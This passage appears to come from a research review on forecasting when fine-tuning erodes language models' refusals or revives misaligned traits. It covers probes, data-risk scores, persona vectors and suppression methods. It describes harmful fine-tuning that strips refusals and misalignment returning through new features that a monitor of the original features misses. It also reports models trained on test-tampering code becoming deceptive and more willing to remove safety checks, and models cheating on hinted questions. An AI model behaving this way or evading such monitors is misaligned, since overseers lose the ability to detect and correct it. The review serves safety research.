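Zhao and colleagues had found a signal for harmfulness at the last token of the request and a separate signal for refusal at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text after the request. The model computes the first word of its answer at this second position. Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes at both positions on each original model, then applied them without retraining to the fine-tuned versions.

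AUROC was close to 1 at both positions in the original models, so they also measured how far apart the scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

$$d' = \frac{\bar s_{\text{harmful}} - \bar s_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score in each group and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. Retention of 1 means that the frozen probe separates the two groups as well as it did before fine-tuning. Each model's figure is the median over its deeper layers.

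At the request's last token, fine-tuning barely changed how well the probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones. AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, and retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13. Even in a Ministral model that complied with 92 percent of the harmful requests, the probe separated the two groups as well as in the original. In the models with weakened refusals, the hidden states had typically moved by about half the distance between the average harmful and harmless states, but the two groups stayed about as far apart along the probe's direction. The toy models of fast suppression and slow forgetting would predict this result after 200 steps.

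Retention at the request hardly varies across the 138 models, so it gives them all about the same risk. The small differences that remain are only weakly correlated with the rise in compliance (Spearman 0.16). The correlation is also positive, whereas one would expect it to be negative if models complied because they had stopped recognizing harm.

At the template's last token, median retention fell to 0.38 in models whose refusal weakened, compared with 0.87 in those whose refusal held. The correlation between retention and the rise in compliance was −0.87 across all the models, and between −0.93 and −0.69 among versions of a single model. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved.

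This change barely affects AUROC. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d'$ is 8 in the original model, retention of 0.38 lowers it to about 3, but AUROC falls only from almost exactly 1 to 0.984. Researchers who looked only at AUROC could easily miss the change.

### What the second probe measures

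The researchers repeated the comparison with several other probes. The table gives median retention, with models grouped by whether their refusals weakened.

| Probe | Request, weakened | Request, held | Template, weakened | Template, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refit | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen neural network | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
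| Harmfulness, frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The length probe, which detects whether a request is longer than usual, is a control for general disruption. Fine-tuning trains a model on answers, and the first word of every answer depends on the hidden state at the template's last token, so that state should change whatever the training data is. The length probe did lose separation at that token, even in models that kept their refusals, but it tracked refusal much less well than the harmfulness probe. In all eight families of fine-tunes, the harmfulness probe had lower separation in every model with weakened refusals than in any model with intact ones. This was true of the length probe in only two families.

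The refit probe recovered part of the loss, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented some of the information. But even the refit probe separated the groups less well than the original probe had before fine-tuning. The small neural network lost less than the linear probe, so some of the information that the linear probe could no longer read was still present in a nonlinear form.

The almost perfect scores at the request's last token are partly due to the test set. Its harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, and a probe can pick up differences in style. On unfamiliar harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones from other sources, AUROC in the original models was only 0.83 to 0.96. Retention at the request also fell a little further where refusal weakened, to 0.84 compared with 0.94, so the probe's reading there may vary slightly with refusal.

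More important for forecasting, the probe at the template's end seems to detect something close to refusal itself, one step before the model writes its first word. The probe was trained on labels for harm, but the original models refused most of the harmful requests, so it could also have succeeded by detecting that the model was likely to refuse. Cao and colleagues tested it on harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. It flagged 47 to 83 percent of them, while the probe at the request flagged 1 to 6 percent. If the probe does detect something close to refusal, a strong correlation with compliance is much less surprising.

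### A forecast or a description?

Most of the readings come from finished models, so they describe refusals that have already weakened. To find out which changed first, Cao and colleagues also examined 40 of the LoRA runs at intermediate steps. These are medians at the template's last token, with the runs grouped by whether refusal had weakened by the end:

| Training steps | Retention, weakened | Retention, held | Rise in compliance, weakened | Rise in compliance, held |
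|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 18 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 22 | 0 |

The study's best evidence for an early warning comes from measurements after 25 steps. By then, most of the drop in retention had occurred, but compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. In seven of the eight models, retention was already lower in every run that would end with weakened refusals than in any run that wouldn't.

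A threshold could partly explain the difference in timing. If a model answers a harmful request only after the probe score for that request falls below some value, the average score can fall a long way before many requests reach that value. The probe would then show how far the model had already moved, but not where it would end up. However, a threshold can't easily explain the whole difference, because after step 25 the median score fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 while compliance more than doubled.

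Simpler predictors would also have done well. By step 25, compliance had already risen by 9 points in one group and not at all in the other. Even before the first step, guessing that instruction data weakens refusal and other data doesn't would have been right for 36 of the 40 runs.

The probe picked up some differences in refusal that this rule misses. After training on math, OLMo-2 had the lowest retention of any LoRA model, and this was the only case in which such data weakened refusal. In four combinations of model and dataset, refusal weakened with some seeds and held with others, and retention was lower where it weakened. But the comparisons between seeds use finished models, so they don't show that the difference was visible early in training.

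A prospective test would fix the training step and cutoff in advance. It would need new runs whose outcome isn't obvious from the type of data, such as many seeds of the same combination or mixtures of instructions and exam questions. The probe would also have to predict the outcome better than compliance measured at the same step does.

A cutoff chosen for one model may not work for another, because retention isn't comparable between models. Versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusals retained 0.57 to 0.76 of the original separation, while five versions of Gemma whose compliance had risen by at most 8 points retained only 0.42 to 0.50. A cutoff of 0.55 would miss all of those Qwen versions and flag all five Gemma versions. A developer would have to calibrate the probe on earlier fine-tunes of the same model.

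Forecasting which requests a model will answer after fine-tuning is harder still. In the fine-tuned models, the score at the template's last token separated answered requests from refused ones with a median AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the model. When Cao and colleagues instead used the original model's scores for the same requests, the only scores available before fine-tuning, the median was 0.45 to 0.68, which for some models is no better than guessing.

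For example, Llama's score for a request about collecting email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 after training on Alpaca, and the model complied. A score of 0 is typical of harmless requests and 1 of harmful ones. Two other requests started at 0.97. One, about stealing personal information, ended at 0.99, and the other, about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria, ended at 0.30, so the starting score didn't predict this difference. The model still refused both, so a large drop doesn't always mean it will comply.

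### A broken route to refusal

If a model still recognizes harm but refuses less often, the problem may be in the steps between recognition and refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues argue this about two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They first gave some versions extra safety training, after which harmful requests from their benchmark never succeeded. When they then trained all the weights on 100 harmless examples, up to 85.7 percent of the harmful requests succeeded.

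Part of their evidence concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights, they computed

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to harmful request $i$. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat F$ is the average squared change in log-probability per unit step in the most sensitive direction. After the harmless fine-tuning, it was 11.2 times as large in the final layer's output block. The corresponding increase for correct answers to science questions was only 1.2 times. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output, which turns an internal recognition of harm into a refusal.

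Weaker refusals could also have caused the increase. The gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.96, this gradient quadruples and its square becomes 16 times as large. So even a slight drop in the probability of refusing can make refusals look much more sensitive. But this wouldn't explain why sensitivity fell further in the middle layers.

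The researchers also used the logit lens to compare the scores of words that begin refusals with the scores of words that begin compliant answers. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the safe model's preference for refusal words.

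A patch this close to the output should work wherever the damage began, so the result is only weak evidence of where that was. Cao and colleagues' readings suggest the damage begins earlier. Models with weakened refusals diverged from the others between 30 and 69 percent of the way through the layers, depending on the model. Cao and colleagues also trained mostly with LoRA and on more examples, which may explain some of the difference.

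Refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making the model begin its answer with "I'm sorry" required no additional training and lowered the success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one version of Llama and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another.

Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety representations survived. But almost any language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal, whether or not it recognized the request as harmful. The ten-example result also needs an equivalent of the retain-only control, in which a model that never had safety training receives the same ten examples.

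### Are safety representations preserved or damaged?

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) describe the same kind of failure as damage. They fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples, which is harsher than using harmless data. Attacks then succeeded 69 to 75 percent of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA.

Before fine-tuning, they had identified a small set of perpendicular directions associated with refusal. As training went on, the hidden states for harmful requests pointed less and less along these directions. The directions themselves also turned. If the columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ are the $k$ refusal directions before fine-tuning and after $t$ steps, the amount of turning is

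$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_0^\top B_t\rVert_*,$$

where the norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The drift is 0 if the two sets span the same space and 1 if they are perpendicular. If every direction turned by 40 degrees, it would be $1-\cos 40^\circ \approx 0.23$. Because drift rose along with attack success, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri argue that fine-tuning displaces the refusal structure and doesn't merely leave it unused. Some of the measured drift may come from estimation error, since refusal directions are harder to find in a model that rarely refuses.

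They also have evidence that the displacement matters. They trained small edits to the hidden states on the same harmful examples and penalized any change along the original refusal directions. Attacks on Llama then succeeded at most 2 percent of the time. Similar edits without the penalty degraded the refusal directions and made attacks more successful. But the penalty may also have made the harmful examples harder to learn in general, since accuracy on math problems was 67 percent, versus 76 percent for LoRA.

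The studies reach different conclusions, "preserved" or "damaged", mostly because they measured different representations. Cao and colleagues tested both kinds in the same models. Where refusal weakened, the harmfulness direction at the request kept 101 percent of its separation, while the refusal direction at the template's end kept 43 percent. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also found damage to refusal directions. Their LoRA models' answers still scored 0.87 to 0.89 out of 1 for awareness that requests were harmful, so recognition of harm seems to have survived there too.

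The studies disagree about what happens to the refusal signal. Guo and colleagues describe it as intact but outweighed by a stronger signal to comply, while Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe it as displaced. In Cao and colleagues' study, a refit probe recovered part of the separation that the frozen probe had lost. This result gives some support to displacement but also points to a real loss. The logit lens can't resolve the disagreement because it shows only the part of the signal that already resembles output words.

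Harmful fine-tuning can weaken even the separation between harmful and harmless requests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six chat models on 100 harmful examples and applied frozen probes at several depths. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. Accuracy at their original thresholds was much worse, at most 60 percent in 49 of 72 tests, because the scores of all requests had shifted together. Vocabulary alone could explain part of the separation, since a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of about 0.84.

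They also probed three base models that had never had safety training. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models built from them. Models therefore learn most of this distinction in pretraining, so its survival through fine-tuning is very weak evidence of whether the safety training survived.

### Forecasts from the data and the starting model

The surviving signal hardly varies and the damaged one changes along with refusal, so researchers who want an earlier forecast have turned to the training data. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of three chat models during harmless fine-tuning. They defined a danger direction as the change in weights produced by training on harmful answers, and a safety direction as the change produced by further safety training. The weights drifted steadily along the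 danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction.

In one run on Dolly, most of this drift came early, while a safety score for the model's answers fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. As in the study of 138 models, an internal measure changed before most of the behavior did. But Llama 3.1 lost its safety more steadily on Alpaca.

Wang and colleagues used the two directions to score individual training examples. For example $z$, let $\Delta W_m(z)$ be the change that one training step on it would make to weight matrix $m$, and let $\hat V$ be a direction scaled to length one. The risk score is

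$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle.$$

Apart from the scaling, this score approximately compares two models. An example scores high if a model trained on harmful answers assigns a higher probability to its answer than a model with extra safety training does. An ordinary-looking example can therefore be risky even if a content filter would not flag it.

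To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in a dataset by risk, took five sets of 1,000 ranging from the highest risk to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B answered harmful questions after fine-tuning on each set from Dolly. The reward model judges only the text of each example, while LARF, an earlier method, compares hidden states.

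| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| LARF | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

With SQSD, success fell at every step in 10 of 12 comparisons across models, datasets and danger directions. A random ordering of five sets would produce this pattern one time in 120. The same pattern appeared in one of six comparisons with the reward model and in none with LARF. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the data correctly for versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

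SQSD's scores are a real forecast because they are computed before the fine-tuning whose outcome they predict, but they don't come from a probe. SQSD's advantage over a simple baseline is also smaller when only the riskiest and safest sets are compared. The average difference between those sets was 49.9 points for SQSD and 43.8 for the reward model, which needs no access to the weights. SQSD works well only when fine-tuning starts from weights that are sensitive to the two directions, and its ranking was less reliable from less sensitive weights. Wang and colleagues found such sensitive weights partly by examining earlier fine-tuning runs.

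Guo and colleagues found that choosing the data carefully gave limited protection. When they trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that an older gradient score rated safest, harmful requests still succeeded 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. The protection may have been limited because of the older score, which ranked data poorly in Wang and colleagues' tests. The training method may also matter. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights in that experiment. When they instead used LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, harmful requests to the standard Llama chat model succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, down from 75.4 percent.

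A simpler score comes from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*. They measure a model's inclination to refuse by subtracting the score of "Sure" from the score of "I" as the first word of its answer to a harmful request. An example is risky if training on it would lower this difference:

$$\text{risk}(z) = g\big(\nabla_\theta L(z)\big)\cdot \nabla_\theta\big(s_{\text{I}} - s_{\text{Sure}}\big),$$

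where $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the example, $s$ is a word's score, and $g$ turns the gradient into the optimizer's step, which training subtracts from the weights. Both gradients come from the model before fine-tuning, and one harmful request is enough to compute the second. Removing high-scoring examples kept the success rate of harmful requests below 6 percent. Hu and colleagues mostly tested datasets that mixed ordinary examples with harmful ones, which should be easier to sort than entirely harmless data. In practice, their method also fine-tunes on the whole dataset first and starts filtering only if the resulting model fails a safety test.

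Neither score can compare models before anyone has chosen the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, tried to do that with the hidden states of unmodified chat models. At each layer $\ell$ they found the direction $v_\ell$ that varied most in the chat model relative to its base model, and measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests were along it. With $L$ layers, the fragility score is

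$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1-|\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big),$$

where $d_\ell$ is the separation in standard deviations and $r_\ell$ is the refusal direction. The score is high when harmful and harmless requests are far apart in late layers along directions unrelated to refusal.

They then fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 Alpaca examples. Among the models that were safe before fine-tuning, the one with the lowest fragility score also complied least with harmful requests after training on the largest set. With at most seven models to compare, this match would occur by chance at least one time in seven. The score is also a sum over layers, so a model with more layers tends to score higher even if its refusals are no more fragile. A better test would compare the full ranking across many models and check whether the score still predicts compliance after adjusting for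 depth.

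## Forecasting the return of misaligned traits

Fine-tuning can make a model harmful even when users ask for nothing harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated questions is called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented similar code as material for a security course. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice can also cause it. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

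Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that it mostly affects answers to innocent questions and leaves responses to harmful ones largely unchanged. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. They think pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. If so, the trait is in the model before the bad training starts, and researchers might be able to measure how close it is to appearing in the model's behavior.

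### Projecting training data onto a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure traits such as malice and sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute one. The model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. Researchers then average the hidden states over the words of each group's remaining answers, and the persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

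To forecast the effect of a dataset, Chen, Arditi and colleagues compare its answers with those the model would have given by itself:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i')\big]\cdot \hat v,$$

where $y_i$ is the training answer to prompt $x_i$, $y_i'$ is the model's own answer, $h$ is the average hidden state over an answer, and $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length one. If the training answers average 3 along the malice direction and the model's own answers average 1, the difference is 2, and training should make the model more malicious. They reported that datasets with larger differences produced larger changes in the trait.

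Like the SQSD score for refusal, this forecast needs only the data and the starting model. The obvious alternative is a judge that reads the training answers.

The forecast also depends on how well the vector measures its trait. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the impoliteness direction identified contemptuous answers with an AUROC of 0.98. The sycophancy direction, with its sign reversed, reached only 0.57 when separating answers centered on pushing back against the user from answers with no pushback.

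### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues searched for the relevant directions without choosing a trait first. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's hidden states. Using 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, they compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the toxic persona, was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

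The rise in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the researchers had selected the feature using many of the same models and the same 44 questions, so this result did not test the feature on new cases. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It reports related features in four open-weight models, where steering with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of answers misaligned.

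Fine-tuning on bad data weakens other features, including some related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes these as protective. Strengthening them re-aligns a misaligned model, but many cause little misalignment when weakened in a healthy one. Forecasting might therefore require measuring both the harmful features and how strong the protective ones remain.

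The best evidence for an early warning comes from mixtures of good and bad data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. The toxic persona became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad. The misalignment score stayed at zero until the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice or 75 percent for code.

The toxic persona feature rose with less bad data than it took to produce visible misbehavior. But each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the experiment doesn't show the feature rising earlier within one training run. The models trained on 5 percent bad data also didn't go on to misbehave. Testing whether they were closer to misbehaving would require training them further on bad data and comparing them with models that get the same training and look equally safe beforehand, but in which the feature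 is less active.

In a second case, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that passes tests by tampering with them. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest code. In other tests, the model trained on tampering was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The feature revealed a problem that the main test had missed, but so did a wider set of behavioral tests.

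### A forecast from the first training step

A model's probability of giving a misaligned answer can rise long before such answers appear in samples. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each test question $q_i$ came with a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length. The margin between them, and the forecast of how it will move, are

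$$M_i = \log p(a_i^+\mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^-\mid q_i), \qquad R_i = \nabla_\theta M_i \cdot u,$$

where $u$ is the direction in which the first training step moves the weights. If $R_i$ is positive, that step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or on the same code framed as teaching material. The first-step readings correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margins moved, in measurements up to step 375.

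That correlation is strong for a reading taken in advance, but most of it reflects how easily each question's margin moves under any training. Across questions, the readings for the two framings correlated at 0.99, so either dataset would have given almost the same forecast. Ordinary chat data pushed the margins toward misalignment slightly more than insecure code did. The first step favored misalignment slightly more with the insecure framing, but after training, models gave misaligned answers more often with the educational framing (4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time) than with the insecure one (1.8 to 5.2 percent). The forecast predicted changes in probability well but did not predict which dataset would produce more misaligned answers.

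Nadaf's interventions are better evidence that the trait exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the original model identical answers, preceded by a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and extracted the directions along which its hidden states differed most. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. However, the model also did not learn to give the bad advice, so the intervention may have prevented it from imitating any reckless speaker.

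Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. So even if misalignment can't develop without a particular direction, measuring that direction afterward can miss some of the misalignment.

Nadaf also tested whether editing the weights removes a trait or only hides it. After an edit meant to clear the trait directions, Nadaf added the trait back to the hidden states at increasing strengths. Misaligned answers became more likely at the same strength as without the edit, and about 97 percent of the newly extracted trait lay in the space that the edit had supposedly cleared. The test requires no retraining. However, adding the same directions to the original model, which had not been trained on bad data, caused misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of its answers. The strength needed may therefore measure how easily the trait can be induced in any model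 of this kind, rather than how close a particular model is to relapse.

### Traits that are present from the start

Persona vectors form very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humor at 17 points while OLMo-3 7B was being pretrained. A model can't reliably follow instructions during pretraining, so they described a character named Alex and had the model continue the story. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but adding them to the finished chat model still brought out the traits. An 8-billion-parameter Apertus model gave similar results.

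The researchers also steered the model after each later stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened steering's effect only on rudeness. The effect on malice and sycophancy fell mainly after DPO, and later reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly more. DPO seems to have made these traits harder to bring out but not to have removed the directions behind them, much as it left GPT-2 able to write toxic text.

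Nearly every chat model contains a malice vector, so finding one can't help forecast relapse. The model's response to steering might help, because it varies between training stages. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't try to bring the traits back by fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether suppression lasts longer in models that respond less to steering. A direct test would train the versions from before and after DPO on the same bad advice and compare how quickly each became malicious.

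A disposition can also be absent from a model's behavior until one specific kind of training brings it out. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents about Ducky didn't make the models discourage friendships. After further training on only the duck-style explanations, however, the models began telling users to let their friendships lapse. Across three characters and two models, the habit left out of this second round of training rose from 0 percent of answers to between 23 and 93 percent. Training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar habits instead, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced the omitted habit in at most 10 percent of answers.

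Steering could reveal the link in advance. Adding the vector for the first habit, with no further training, brought out the second in up to 60 to 90 percent of answers, depending on the character. This still happened after the researchers removed any overlap between the two habits' vectors. Forecasts that project training data onto one trait at a time could therefore miss the link, because duck-style explanations might have no component along a vector for discouraging friendships and still bring that behavior out.

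Instructing the Qwen model to adopt the first habit also brought out the second, which appeared in 45 to 56 percent of answers, compared with none in a model that hadn't been given the documents. In this case, a behavioral test gives much the same warning as steering and doesn't need access to hidden states. Both methods require the tester to guess which habit to try.

### When internal signs and behavior come apart

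Rao and colleagues looked for internal signs of misalignment in the path the weights take during training. They used small LoRA adapters to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's path. To detect turns, they computed the cosine between two lines drawn from the adapter's weights at a given step, one to the weights five steps earlier and the other to the weights five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back.

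A spike appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but no similar spike appeared in the later phases, so spikes did not consistently accompany changes in behavior. The result covers one model and mainly one dataset. It concerns the shape of a path through the weights and doesn't test whether persona vectors track misalignment.

The same experiment casts doubt on how easily misalignment can be reversed. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice failed to misalign it again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they report, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model a second time. Wang and colleagues had reported similarly fast realignment in GPT-4o, where 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment. A length control would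 be a useful check there too. A probe that seemed to forecast recovery in such experiments might only be detecting the answer length the model had learned.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found a different way for an internal sign to lose its meaning. They identified 20 features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could both cause and repair misalignment, and penalized changes in the harmful direction during fine-tuning:

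$$\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{0})^2 \;+\; \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{0}-z_k)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is a feature's activity, $z_k^0$ is its activity in the original model, $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall.

The penalty worked well for one pass through the data. One setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of bad training data, and the models still learned the narrow task. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties.

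Misalignment seems to have returned through other features that had the same effect. It still returned when the researchers froze all the layers after the blocked one, so changes in those layers weren't necessary. Copying the original model's hidden states into the blocked layer as the model wrote its answer eliminated the misalignment, which means the signal for misalignment was already present at that layer. When the researchers searched the layer again, they found more features that could control misalignment, and blocking these as well kept the rate lower.

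A monitor that tracked only the original 20 features could easily have missed the relapse, because the penalty kept them near their normal values. Something similar happened when Song and colleagues trained models to lower J-Access. Searching again for relevant features in each new version of the model would help, but the search requires a model that already misbehaves, so it comes too late for a forecast.

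### Equal suppression, unequal durability

To test forecasts of relapse, researchers need models that look equally safe but later behave differently. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) produced such models in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on insecure code until 29.5 percent of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. They then suppressed the misalignment with several methods and trained the resulting models on the insecure code again.

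The paper's own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model is given the beginning of a misaligned answer for some of its answers and has to learn to recover. Prefix-SFT uses similar misaligned beginnings but trains the model to copy a fixed correction. GRPO is the same kind of reinforcement learning as PEARL without the misaligned beginnings. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs.

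| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Inoculation (insecure code learned under a "malicious assistant" prompt) | 3.4 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
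| Fine-tuning on secure code | 4.6 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| Training to recognize its own text | 5.2 | 14.1 | 25.7 |
| Gradient ascent on misaligned answers | 32.1 | 12.7 | 23.1 |
| None (original model, never misaligned) | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |

Prefix-SFT and PEARL initially have similar rates of misalignment. On another 48 questions, Prefix-SFT starts at 1.2 percent and PEARL at 1.6 percent. After 18,000 examples, Prefix-SFT's rate on those questions is 12.5 percent and PEARL's is 2.0 percent. Choosing the method with the lower initial rate could therefore mean choosing the one that later becomes about six times as misaligned.

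Across the nine methods in the table, however, the initial rate predicts the final rate well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. If we leave out the method that failed to suppress the behavior, the initial rate's correlation with the later increase is still 0.71. An internal measure would therefore be most useful for comparing models whose initial rates are nearly equal.

The original model, in the last row, had no suppressed misalignment to recover, yet it ended up more misaligned than any of the treated models. The increases in the treated models could therefore come from new learning, so they don't show that an old disposition survived. PEARL seems to have made the model harder to misalign than it was originally. A probe for leftover misalignment might miss this resistance entirely.

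Some of PEARL's advantage also comes from extra computation. In an experiment where GRPO had as many sampled answers as PEARL, GRPO rose only from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, while PEARL stayed at about 0.1 percent.

He and colleagues also trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Here the score is the percentage of questions that GPT-OSS answered correctly without the hint but got wrong in the suggested way with it:

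| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

The unrelated examples, which were math and coding problems with worked solutions, roughly doubled the rate of cheating but did not revive the broad misalignment caused by insecure code. In models where fine-tuning on safe answers had suppressed that misalignment, its rate fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent. A forecast of whether a trait will return therefore has to specify the future training data, just as a forecast for forgotten facts does.

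The ranking also depends on the model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 cheated less after PEARL (1.6 percent) than after ordinary fine-tuning (3.9 percent). But after 2,000 cheating examples, the version that had received ordinary fine-tuning cheated less.

He et al. didn't test whether any internal measure predicts these outcomes, but their models would suit such a test well. A useful probe would have to rate Prefix-SFT models as riskier than PEARL models before either are exposed to more insecure code. It would also have to distinguish durable from fragile runs of the same method, since no probe is needed to tell which method was used.

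## Predicting recovery under jailbreaks and unfamiliar inputs

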